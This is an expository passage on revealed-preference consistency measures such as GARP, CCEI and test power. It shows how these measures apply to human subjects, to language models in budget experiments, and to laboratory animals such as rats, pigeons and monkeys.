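Because each target belongs to its own occasion, the 35 per cent saving from swapping purchases between occasions doesn't count. Polisson and Quah think this is right. Someone may want a bigger meal during a festival even though food costs more then, and that isn't inefficient.

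Echenique had seen an earlier version of their note and recommends its wording, so the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how loosely people may describe it. With a trained agent, the loose description would be badly misleading. The utility in Polisson and Quah's statement is whichever function fits the choices best, and it need not resemble the reward function, so a CCEI of 0.9 does not mean that the agent lost a tenth of its return.

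Their reply leaves open whether a higher score means a more consistent chooser. Echenique invents two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two personalities. The first personality spends nine tenths of the budget on the second good, and the other spends nine tenths on the first good. Alice uses her first personality in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Over ten periods with prices switching between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), both get a CCEI of exactly 0.8. The Houtman-Maks index separates them. Removing one of Alice's choices leaves a consistent record, so she scores 0.9, but five of Bob's must be removed, so he scores 0.5.

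Scores can even move in the wrong direction. In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, two personalities split their spending over different pairs of goods. As each concentrates its spending on a single good, the distance between their spending shares grows from 1 to about 1.41, yet the CCEI rises from 0.42 to 0.5. Echenique points out that Varian's index and the money pump index have the same problem in this example. He recommends reporting several measures together, which takes little extra work when the choices come from a simulator.

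### A perfect score despite a violation

A CCEI of 1 does not guarantee that the choices satisfy GARP. Suppose a chooser buys (1, 3) for 4 when both prices are 1, then (3, 1) for 7 when the first good's price has doubled. On the first occasion (3, 1) would also have cost 4, so the chooser revealed a preference for (1, 3). On the second occasion (1, 3) would have cost only 5, so the chooser revealed a strict preference for (3, 1), which violates GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, (3, 1) no longer fits the first one, and the contradiction disappears. The choices therefore pass at every e below 1, and the CCEI is 1. The money pump index for the same choices is 2/11, or about 0.18.

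Echenique, Lee and Shum give an extreme case with three purchases linked by two ties. The CCEI is again 1, but the trader's profit can be arbitrarily close to the chooser's total spending.

The minimum cost index misses such violations too, because deleting a tied comparison adds nothing to the index. The money pump and Houtman-Maks indices catch them, but can jump when the data change slightly. If the chooser above had bought (3.01, 1) on the second occasion, a difference of a hundredth of a unit, that bundle would have cost 4.01 on the first, just over the budget. There would be no loop, and the money pump index would fall from 0.18 to 0. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) describes the general trade-off. The Afriat and Varian indices change smoothly with the data but can give a perfect score to choices that no utility function explains, while the Houtman-Maks index avoids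 that error but jumps.

Andrews wants a smooth score, because an engineer could then use 1 − CCEI as a penalty while training a model, and proves that a suitable choice of prices removes the problem with ties. The lemma has four conditions:

- The tester draws the prices for each occasion independently, from a continuous distribution.
- Income is fixed, or the tester draws it independently of the prices.
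- Each choice depends only on the prices and income of its own occasion.
- The chooser spends the whole budget.

Then, with probability one, the CCEI is 1 exactly when the choices satisfy GARP.

The proof starts from the example, where the tie on the first occasion needed prices a and b with 3a + b = 4. Those prices form a line in the plane of possible prices, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on a given line. The same holds for every pair of occasions, so the probability of any tie is zero. Without ties, every comparison in a violating loop is strict. The budgets can then shrink a little while every comparison still holds, so the CCEI stays below 1.

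Experimenters can easily break these conditions by accident when testing trained agents. Ties are very common when prices are whole numbers of steps. If an agent's memory carries over from one budget to the next, its choices depend on earlier prices, so the experimenter has to reset the memory between budgets.

### Choosers with no preferences

Some test designs cannot detect inconsistent preferences. If one budget lies entirely inside another, as when prices stay the same and the money doubles, the bundle chosen from the larger budget is never affordable in the smaller one, so the two choices cannot conflict. Dean and Martin mention a more extreme case, in which the choice sets share no options and every pattern of choice passes.

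In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed what is now the standard measure of how demanding a test design is. The tester simulates many choosers who pick bundles at random from the experiment's budgets, usually with every point on the budget line equally likely. The test's power is the share of these simulated choosers who fail it.

The calculation is easy to do by hand for two budgets of 8, one at prices (2, 1) and one at prices (1, 2). On the first budget line, the quantity of the first good runs from 0 to 4. A random bundle on that line is affordable at the second prices only if this quantity is at least 8/3, which happens a third of the time. By symmetry, a random bundle on the second line is affordable at the first prices a third of the time. GARP fails only if both happen, so the power is 1/9. Eight out of nine random choosers pass, so a trained agent's pass is almost no evidence of consistent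 preferences. If the tester offers each budget five times, a random chooser fails whenever at least one of its five bundles on each line is affordable at the other prices, and the power rises to about 75 per cent.

The idea of representing irrationality by random choice goes back to Gary Becker, as Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) note in *Are consumers rational?*. In 1962 Becker pointed out that consumers who choose at random will still, on average, obey the law of demand and buy less of a good when it becomes dearer. The budget does this by itself. A random point on a budget line costs half the budget in each good on average, so average purchases of a good are

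budget ÷ (2 × price)

and they fall as its price rises. An agent that collects fewer crosses when crosses become more expensive has therefore not shown that it wants anything.

Averaging choices before testing them can make random behaviour look consistent, as it does with Becker's consumers. At prices (2, 1), random choosers with 8 to spend buy (2, 4) on average, and at prices (1, 2) they buy (4, 2), the same pair of purchases that passed GARP earlier. A chooser maximising the product of the two quantities would buy exactly these amounts. If an experimenter averaged a random agent's purchases over enough episodes at each set of prices, the agent's CCEI would be close to 1, so the test has to use the individual choices.

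Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which Beatty and Crawford applied to revealed preference in 2011, combines power with the observed results:

predictive success = share of observed choosers that pass − share of random choosers that pass

If 95 per cent of a group of agents passed the design with two single budgets, the measure would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, because 89 per cent of random choosers pass it too. A value of 1 means that every observed chooser passes and no random chooser does. A negative value means that random choosers pass more often than the observed ones.

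Dean and Martin make the same kind of subtraction with an index instead of a pass rate. Deleting comparisons worth 0.16 per cent of spending was enough to make the average household consistent, but simulated households choosing at random from the same budgets needed only 0.45 per cent, so the low figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Dean and Martin also pooled the purchases of thirty households and treated them as one chooser. These pools needed about 12 per cent, against 8 per cent for pools of random choosers, so a mixture of several stable preferences can score worse than random choice.

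The test's power depends on the distribution used to simulate random choices. Real shoppers rarely spend everything on one good, so simulated choices spread evenly over the budget line may be a poor comparison. Some researchers draw the simulated choices from the observed spending shares instead. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues go further and build a significance test for a single chooser, using only that chooser's own purchases.

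A permutation test can use random behaviour as the null hypothesis. The tester reduces each purchase to the proportions between the goods, which define a ray from the origin. The tester then shuffles the rays among the budgets, extends or shortens each to meet its new budget line, and computes the CCEI of the shuffled record. If the chooser picked proportions without regard to prices, the true record is no more likely than any shuffled one. The tester rejects randomness only if the true record's CCEI is high compared with those of the shuffled records.

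In the two-good failure, the chooser bought the goods in the ratio 3:2 at prices (2, 1) and 2:3 at prices (1, 2). The only other arrangement swaps these ratios, which gives bundles of about (2.3, 3.4) at the first prices and (3.4, 2.3) at the second. Each bundle would then cost 9.1 at the other prices, so the swapped record has a CCEI of 1, compared with 0.875 for the actual record.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues prove that the test is exact for any number of choices, so it wrongly rejects random choice no more often than its stated error rate. It also accounts for weak designs automatically. If the budgets barely overlap, most shuffled records score 1 too, so a score of 1 for the actual record isn't statistically significant. Three choices have only six arrangements, so the result can never be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

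The test never rejects the null for an agent that buys the two goods in equal numbers whatever they cost. Such an agent could be consistently maximising a utility function for goods that are useful only in pairs, but all its rays are the same, so shuffling them changes nothing. The test therefore cannot distinguish a firm preference from a fixed habit. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a close variant in which the null hypothesis is random choice among the options on offer, partly because that helps to identify models that select the same option in every round.

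Echenique, Lee and Shum started from the opposite null hypothesis, that households maximise utility and errors in the recorded prices cause the apparent violations. Of their 494 households, 396 violated GARP, yet their test could not reject rationality. Price errors cannot explain violations by an agent in a simulator, because the experimenter sets the prices and records them exactly.

### Why 0.95 is not a standard

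Many papers treat a CCEI of 0.95 as good enough, a threshold Varian chose "perhaps for sentimental reasons". Other papers use 0.90 or 0.99. The software package PrefGraph computes these scores, and its documentation, *Efficiency and Power Indices*, describes anything from 0.95 up to 1 as near-rational but warns that a high score means little when power is low.

If every budget is the same size and no price is ever more than 5 per cent lower on one occasion than on another, every chosen bundle costs at least 95 per cent of the budget on every occasion, so no agent can have a CCEI below 0.95. Random choosers can still violate GARP under these conditions. With two budgets at prices (1.05, 1) and (1, 1.05), they do so almost a quarter of the time, more often than at (2, 1) and (1, 2), but their violations are all tiny. A tester who intends to report the CCEI therefore needs prices that vary a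 lot, and should measure random choosers' CCEI scores as well as how often they violate GARP.

The number of budgets matters as much as the prices. Adding choices to a record can easily lower its CCEI but can never raise it, because any loop in the original choices is still there. For example, an agent that samples its actions might sensibly buy (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2), but pick a random point on the budget line one time in twenty.

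| Times the tester offers each budget | Chance that the agent violates GARP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 25 | 12% |
| 250 | 97% |

The agent is equally reliable in every row. With still more choices, its CCEI falls towards 0.5, the lowest score these prices allow, because the agent eventually makes nearly the worst possible mistake on each budget. The Houtman-Maks index settles near 0.99 because the share of choices that the tester has to discard stays about the same. A simulator makes it easy to run thousands of budgets, but an agent tested on 5,000 is likely to look worse on the CCEI than an equally consistent person tested on 50.

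Two designs with equal power can still give scores that aren't comparable. Echenique gives an example with three goods and a chooser whose preferences change between two choices. It spends nearly everything on good 2 in the first choice and nearly everything on good 3 in the second. At prices (1, 1, 0.1) followed by (1, 0.1, 1), this chooser has a CCEI of about 0.2. If the second prices are (0.1, 1, 1) instead, it passes GARP. The two designs differ only in how the goods are labelled, so random choosers fail them equally often. Bronars's method measures a design's power to catch random choice, but a trained agent is more likely to have some systematic fault, such as wanting one object when it starts on the left of the maze and another when it starts on the right. The tester can build simulated agents with that fault and check how often they violate GARP on the chosen budgets.

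## How consistent are people and language models in budget experiments?

Supermarket records are a poor way to test whether one person chooses consistently, because several people shop for one household and prices rarely change enough for budgets to cross. Economists therefore began testing GARP in the laboratory. In the standard design, one person chooses from a series of budgets, and the experimenter sets the prices, often at random, so that the budget lines cross. In a typical round, the person divides 100 points between two accounts. A point might buy 0.8 tokens in account A but 0.2 in account B, and the rates change every round. A coin toss decides which account pays out.

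At the end, the experimenter picks one round at random and pays only for that round. If the experimenter paid for every round, the rounds would add up to one large budget. A cautious person could then spread the risk across rounds, filling A in one round and B in the next, and the separate choices would look contradictory.

### People

In *GARP for Kids*, William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry (2001) let children choose between bundles of crisps and juice. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds and roughly six in ten of the eleven-year-olds satisfied GARP. The eleven-year-olds did about as well as university students. In *Giving According to GARP*, James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) asked students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, and varied how much a token was worth to each of them. Nine in ten students satisfied GARP, and most of the others came close. Only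 about a quarter were purely selfish, so generous choices can be as consistent as selfish ones.

Syngjoo Choi, Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2007) gave each person 50 budgets in the two-account gamble described above. Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a similar experiment with a large panel of Dutch households. David Ahn and colleagues (2014) added a third asset. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, later tested the data from Ahn's experiment against GARP and computed the CCEI.

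| Experiment | People | Budgets each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, snacks | 31 aged seven, 42 aged eleven, 55 students | 11 | Consistency improves up to age eleven, then levels off |
| Andreoni and Miller, giving | 176 | 8 for most, 11 for some | 18 violated GARP |
| Choi, Fisman and colleagues, risk | 93 | 50 | Most had a CCEI above 0.9 |
| Choi, Kariv and colleagues, risk | 1,182 | 25 | Mean CCEI 0.881 |
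| Ahn and colleagues, three assets | 154 | 50 | 20 satisfied GARP, mean CCEI 0.870 |

The pass rates in the table aren't comparable, because a longer record of choices has more chances to include a violation. In Ahn's data only 13 per cent of people passed, yet the average CCEI was nearly as high as in the Dutch panel.

The Dutch study is the main reason economists take the CCEI seriously as a measure of how well people make decisions. Other things equal, people whose CCEI was one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, but this correlation cannot show that consistency made them richer. There is also some doubt about whether the score measures a trait of the person. Aguiar and Kashaev cite Felix Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that the CCEI and similar indices depend heavily on how the experimenter designs the measurement.

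Consistent people can still choose badly. Someone who spends the whole budget on account A, whatever the prices, has a CCEI of 1. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever A is more expensive, this person could have had more tokens at the same odds by choosing B. Choi, Kariv and colleagues detected this by testing each person's choices together with their mirror image, in which the accounts swap places. Suppose the person has 8 to spend at prices (2, 1) and buys (4, 0). The mirror image is (0, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle cost 8 when chosen but would have cost 4 at the other's prices, so the combined data violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.5. This test works only because the experimenter knows that the accounts are interchangeable, which GARP alone does not take into account.

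### GPT-3.5

A language model is a neural network that produces text a piece at a time. Engineers first train it to predict human writing. They then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning, often with a policy-gradient method, using rewards for each answer from human raters or an automatic check. Language models are therefore the closest thing to a trained policy-gradient agent that anyone has tested in a standard budget experiment. They are only a partial match, because any consistency might come entirely from learning to predict human writing rather than from the rewards.

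In the first such test, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the 100-point task in four versions: two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for itself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. Each version had 100 runs of 25 budgets. They also recruited 347 Americans and split them between the standard task and two variations.

The first variation states prices the other way round, as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", but keeps the budgets the same. The second variation replaces the budget line with a menu of 11 options from that line.

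| Mean CCEI | Risk | Time | Giving | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard task | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard task | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reversed | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, menu of 11 | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

On the standard task, GPT-3.5 scored higher than the human sample in all four versions, and between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs had a CCEI of 1. The budgets could detect random choice, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Rewording the task without changing the budgets lowered GPT-3.5's scores sharply and human scores by less.

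Chen and colleagues also estimated which utility function best fitted the choices. Their formula has a weight on the first good, where 0.5 means both goods count equally, and a curvature, where 1 means the chooser buys whatever is cheaper. People's weights ranged from 0.513 for time to 0.735 for giving, where they favoured themselves, and their curvatures ranged from 0.330 to 0.981. GPT-3.5's weights all lay between 0.501 and 0.512 and its curvatures between 0.466 and 0.520, so it traded off its own payoff against a stranger's almost exactly as it traded off meat against tomatoes.

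With both numbers at 0.5, the formula describes a chooser who maximises √a + √b, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods. The simple rule of dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates on the screen produces the same choices. If a point buys 0.8 units of A or 0.2 units of B, the rule puts 80 points on A and 20 on B. That yields 64 units of A and 4 of B, and √64 + √4 = 10 is the maximum for this budget. GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores are therefore about what one would expect from a program that did a little arithmetic with the numbers in the prompt and had no preference for either good. Neither the estimates nor GARP can show whether GPT-3.5 did that or something more elaborate.

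The results under the reversed wording partly fit this suspicion. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split, when the task looked unfamiliar. But a model that always split its points evenly would pass GARP, because it would be maximising the product of the two quantities. The proportional rule applied to reversed prices would also pass, since it always buys equal amounts of both goods. Only a mixture of rules could have lowered the score to 0.698. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 reliably bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, with correlations of −0.95 or stronger. Under the reversed wording, the correlation was −0.05 for risk and +0.27 for giving, so in the giving task it tended, if anything, to buy relatively more of a good as its relative price rose.

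### Later models and other prompts

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and giving tasks on four newer models, two large and two small. In their standard version, the model answers one budget at a time, with the earlier rounds in its context. They compared this with a version that puts all 25 budgets in a single prompt and another that offers a menu of 21 options per round.

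| Mean CCEI | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, standard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Risk, single prompt | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Risk, menu of 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.902 |
| Giving, standard | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Giving, single prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| Giving, menu of 21 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

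Human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for giving. The large models score above both ranges, and the menu format no longer lowers their scores. The small models seem about as consistent as careful people in one format, but only as consistent as quite careless people in another. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, several generations before those in use in late 2026. Since the large models had already reached the test's ceiling, it could hardly distinguish between their successors.

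Wang and colleagues also told the models to answer as each of 14 personas, such as a man, a woman or a mathematician. None of the 112 comparisons with the standard version showed a significant change in CCEI. In a second set of experiments, mostly bargaining and sharing games, the same personas changed the models' decisions in 36 per cent of comparisons. This makes it hard to infer a model's goals from its consistency within a conversation, because a model that adopts different preferences on request can score 1.000 with each set.

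In contrast, *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports that giving OpenAI's o1-mini a professional role can sharply reduce its consistency. The mean CCEI was 0.127 for a biotechnology expert and 0.298 for an economist, compared with 0.916 for an agent with no speciality. These figures are hard to believe. Wen lists 88 GARP violations for the biotechnology expert over 100 runs. If that means 88 runs failed, the other 12 each scored 1 and contribute 0.12 to the mean, so the failing runs must have averaged less than 0.01. Wen also gives a CCEI of 0.873 for Chen and colleagues' GPT, well below all four standard results that Chen and colleagues report. Wang and colleagues' null result deserves more weight because it comes from four models and a documented procedure.

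*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* applied a budget experiment to moral opinions, putting five questions to 39 models, such as whether one may withhold the truth to spare somebody pain. Each of 161 rounds offered 100 combinations of answers that satisfied a linear constraint, so agreeing more strongly with one statement had a price in terms of the others. Some prices were negative, because the strongest possible agreement is not everyone's ideal answer. The experimenter, Avner Seror, does not regard the models' answers as satisfying GARP. He instead tested whether they were more consistent than random picks from the same menus. Seven models passed at the 5 per cent level, and about two would be expected to pass by chance. A few models therefore show some structure, but the test could not rule out random choice for most models. The menus may be part of the reason, since 100 random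 options need not include the answer that a consistent model would have given.

These scores are far below the near-perfect scores on money, and the design probably explains part of the gap. Five questions and 161 rounds leave far more room for contradictions than two accounts and 25 rounds. A model can also divide points in proportion to exchange rates without understanding risk, but there is no comparable shortcut for weighing honesty against privacy.

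### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without this step on the four axioms of expected utility, the theory that a chooser ranks gambles by their average utility. Two of the axioms require a complete ranking without cycles. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Independence requires that someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. These conditions are stricter than GARP, which allows any stable ranking of bundles.

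Models that reasoned first complied more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues then closely examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. It took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount, which is the textbook answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding by Liu and colleagues that choices were almost completely rational with written reasoning, but were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities without it.

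This is good evidence that reasoning makes choices more orderly, but the order may come from remembering what economics textbooks recommend. A model that computes expected values because it has read thousands of worked exercises will pass any test built from similar exercises. Random prices stop it from recalling the answer to a particular budget, but it can still recall the method. Qwen3-4B did depart from the textbook in one respect, by nearly always preferring known odds to unknown ones. When Tak and colleagues told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even at very favourable odds. Its scores on the axioms fell only modestly under such emotional prompts.

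### What the scores leave out

Andrews points out that the GPT-3.5 experiment used two goods and relatively few budgets, and the same is true of its successors. Experiments with two goods cannot detect preferences that cycle only among three or more bundles. People in Ahn's experiment faced a harder test, with twice as many budgets and an extra asset, so comparing their 0.870 with GPT-3.5's 0.998 would be unfair to them. GPT-3.5 should be compared with the 347 Americans, who did the same task.

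The 100 runs in these experiments all come from the same network, so they are more like one person taking the test 100 times than like 100 different people. A high average shows that the network is consistent within a conversation. To test whether its preferences stay the same between conversations, the tester would have to pool choices from separate runs and apply GARP to the pool. Wang and colleagues' standard format also shows the model the earlier rounds, which makes consistency easier because the model can copy the pattern of its previous answers. People remember earlier rounds too, but less exactly.

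Wording and layout are the hardest problem, because GARP uses only prices and quantities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores a model gives to each option just before choosing as utilities. It finds a clear difference between coherence about economic content and indifference to features that should not matter. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such features in a task closer to ordinary shopping, where agents chose from pages of eight products arranged in two rows. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column and Claude towards the middle two. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

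The same experimenters ran a simpler check in which products differed only in price or rating. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper item about 9 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed an item rated 0.1 stars higher 29 per cent of the time. A budget experiment with a fixed layout would hide such habits or make them look like preferences. For example, an agent that always takes the leftmost item is perfectly consistent until the items are rearranged. Andrews addresses this by generating each budget as numbers first, describing it in several ways, and counting any contradiction between choices made under different descriptions as a violation. If Chen and colleagues had pooled their two price wordings this way, GPT-3.5's average CCEI for risk could not have exceeded 0.901, because adding choices never raises a CCEI.

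### Training for consistency, and training for reward

Engineers might use GARP to train for consistency as well as to measure it. Andrews reports no experiment with the proposed penalty of 1 − CCEI. Aguiar and Kashaev worry that such a penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and they build consistency into the training data instead. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 budgets over three goods. For each budget, their program drew a random bundle and kept it if the consumer's choices so far, including the new one, satisfied GARP. Otherwise it drew again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

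They used these records to fine-tune Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, and then used it to predict the later choices of Ahn's 154 people from their first 35. The error fell by 31 per cent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 per cent over longer stretches. Predictions improved even for people who were inconsistent, although they were somewhat better for those with a high CCEI (a correlation of 0.46). It is less clear that the improvement came from GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev did not fine-tune a second copy on artificial consumers who chose at random, which would also have taught the model that spending has to add up to the budget. The result also does not show that fine-tuning can make an agent consistent, because Chronos-2 only predicts other people's choices.

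The most useful experiment for trained agents would give the same budgets to one model before and after reinforcement learning, but none of the studies above did this. Tak and colleagues varied whether a model reasons before answering, which is a different comparison, even though developers often use reinforcement learning to improve such reasoning. Wang and colleagues' models differ in size, training text and much else. Rawat notes, more narrowly, that nobody has yet used GARP to test models trained with newer methods that drop the usual assumption that human raters' preferences fit a single scale.

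The nearest result concerns probabilities. Andrews cites Nikhil Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train a language model to forecast events, and tested it for contradictory forecasts that a trader could exploit. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 60 per cent would pay 1.20 for a pair of bets that returns 1. Such contradictions became less common after training, although the reward depended only on what happened. True probabilities never contradict each other, so a model's forecasts should become less contradictory as they get closer to them. Rewarding an agent for reaching one kind of object could make its choices more consistent in the same way, but only among outcomes that the reward distinguishes. Brown and Young rewarded their agents for reaching red crosses, which would not have made their choices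 among rings more consistent in this way.

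## Do animals pass tests of revealed preference?

A language model can read prices in its prompt, but an animal has to learn them from experience, as does an agent that receives only images of a maze. The experimenter therefore has to build the prices into the surroundings. Since the 1970s, researchers have found several ways to do this with rats, pigeons, monkeys, mice and a microscopic worm.

### Lever presses as income

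In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (1975), Kagel, Battalio and colleagues gave rats a limited number of presses to divide between two levers that each delivered a different food or drink. The presses were the rat's income, and the price of a good was the number of presses needed for a given amount.

Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear (1999), in *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats*, describe the routine in detail. A light above each lever stayed on while the rat had presses left and went out when it had used them up. Each press released a drop of flavoured sugar water, and the experimenters changed a price by changing the size of the drop. Most rats spent about a month at one set of prices before facing the next. One rat, choosing between strawberry and orange, had these daily averages:

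| | Presses available | Strawberry drop | Orange drop | Strawberry drunk | Orange drunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 28 days | 80 | 0.05 ml | 0.05 ml | 3.21 ml | 0.79 ml |
| Next 28 days | 73 | 0.05 ml | 0.10 ml | 1.67 ml | 3.96 ml |

When the price of orange fell, the rat's daily income also fell by seven presses, to 73. Economists call this a compensated price change. The rat's old daily average would now have taken about 72 presses, so it could still buy what it used to drink. It spent 33 presses on strawberry, which was consistent with GARP. If it had spent 66 or more, it would have ended up with a bundle it could already have bought in the first month, and the two choices would have violated GARP.

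The test was easy to pass, though. A rat that divided its 73 presses at random would have failed only about one time in ten. A rat that always gave strawberry four presses in five, as this one did at first, would have passed without responding to the new price at all. The fall in strawberry's share of presses from 80 to 46 per cent is better evidence that the rat took account of the price. The CCEI could not have added much, because the old bundle required 72 of the 73 presses at the new prices, so even the worst possible second choice would have scored about 0.99.

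In a later session each day, the same rat chose between a grape drink and a cherry drink containing alcohol. Doubling the size of the grape drop reduced its presses for alcohol only from 71 to 66. The rat passed this test too, so an animal can pass whether it responds strongly or hardly at all to changes in how much drink it gets per press.

*Commodity-choice behavior I* (Kagel, Battalio and Green, 1995) reviews other experiments with similar results, in which animals consistently took less of a good after a compensated rise in its price. When the price changed without compensation, some individuals took less of a good as it became cheaper. A consistent chooser can do this if it buys a lot of the good but wants less of it as it gets richer, because the lower price leaves it better off and it may spend the gain on something it likes more. And Becker's random shoppers bought less of a good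 when its price rose, even though they had no preferences. The direction in which an agent responds to an uncompensated price change is therefore weak evidence for or against consistent preferences.

### Working for food

The two goods can also be food and leisure. Kagel and Battalio (1980), in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, report a test on four pigeons that worked for three-second visits to a food hopper. Once a bird's behaviour had settled, the experimenters halved the food it earned for the same work and gave it half its usual food without work.

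Suppose a bird made 4,000 responses in a session and earned 80 visits. On the new terms, the same work still brings 80 visits, 40 of them free. If the bird now makes 5,000 responses, it gets 90 visits. But at the old wage it could have had 100 visits for that much work, and it chose 80 visits for less work instead. A consistent bird must therefore work no harder than before, and all four worked less. The birds also passed at other wages except the very highest, where either their behaviour was unstable or experiencing the wage had changed their preferences. Kagel and Battalio could not easily find out which, because each data point in that range took at least three months.

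They also describe a check by Allison, Miller and Wozny, who gave rats 5 licks of water for 5 lever presses, then 10 for 10 and 20 for 20. Each lick still took one press, and the rats did the same amount of work, at least when the lever and the water were close together. GPT-3.5 did worse on a comparable check. Its consistency fell sharply when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices in a different form.

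Some results fit the theory less well. One rat chose between root beer and Tom Collins cocktail mix. When the experimenters changed the relative price and later restored it, the rat's consumption did not fully return to its old level, as if the rat had formed a habit. Its choices before the change and after the restoration would satisfy GARP, which allows ties, but would violate Samuelson's weak axiom.

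*Demand curves for animal consumers* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1981) reports that animals treat essential goods such as food and water as complements, so when the price of one rises, they take less of the other too. The most serious breakdown in behaviour came in the early experiments, when the relative price of food and water changed sharply. The rats left part of their income unspent even though they were hungry and thirsty, and they lost a lot of weight. The usual GARP procedure ignores unspent income, so it could have given these rats a perfect score.

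### Monkeys and mice

In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) avoided prices by showing each option on a screen. Two rhesus monkeys chose between two bundles, each containing two liquids. The height of a bar showed how much of each liquid a bundle contained, and the monkey touched the bundle it wanted. Every choice took a single arm movement, whereas a rat's choices took varying numbers of presses. Differences in movement would have complicated the neural recordings the experimenters planned to make later.

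The experimenters looked for indifference instead of setting budgets. They kept one bundle fixed, gave the other 0.1 ml more of one juice, and varied its amount of the second juice until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. Finding one such indifference point took 80 trials, and over several months they found 921. The points join up into indifference curves, which show how much of one juice a monkey would give up for another. One monkey gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant for 0.1 ml of grape. Curves for better and worse bundles never crossed. If they had, the bundle at the crossing would have been exactly as good as both a better bundle and a worse one.

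When the monkeys faced the same pair of bundles repeatedly, they usually took the better one, but not always. If every choice had counted as a preference, these lapses would soon have produced contradictions. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues therefore said that a monkey preferred one bundle to another if it chose that bundle more often when only those two were available, and tested whether these preferences satisfied the axioms. Analysing the neurons would also require repeated trials.

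Choice frequencies suit agents that sample their actions, and they don't make a random chooser look more consistent than it is, as average quantities can. A random chooser picks each of two bundles half the time, even when one contains more of everything. But a monkey that chose the better bundle 55 per cent of the time would have the same ranking as one that chose it 95 per cent of the time, so the error rates are needed too.

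The experimenters tested transitivity in three ways. In the test most like GARP, they arranged four bundles in a chain from a, the worst, to d, the best. They offered the monkey b and c, and inferred the other two steps from the amounts of juice. They then offered a and d to see whether the monkey chose d. Across 106 tests of this kind, including shorter chains, average violation rates ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 per cent of trials. In the other two kinds of test, the highest rates were 13 and 6.25 per cent.

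Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also adapted Afriat's index to 86 of the 106 tests and got scores from 0.83 to 1. These scores are not comparable with the CCEIs of people or language models because the monkeys had no budget lines. The experimenters instead moved the line joining b and c towards zero in small steps until the violation disappeared. The bundles also lay on clearly separate indifference curves. Cycles among bundles that a monkey liked almost equally would have been harder to detect.

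The monkeys also chose from three bundles at a time. Kenneth Arrow's version of the weak axiom requires an animal that chooses one bundle from three to choose it again when one of the others is removed. In 1,438 trials with blackcurrant juice and water, the monkeys chose the best bundle most often, both from the pair and from all three. In another test, the monkeys should have chosen each of three bundles from the same indifference curve a third of the time. Adding 0.1 ml of each liquid to the middle bundle raised its share of choices to 52 per cent. Removing 0.1 ml of each lowered it to 26 per cent, although that fall was not quite statistically significant.

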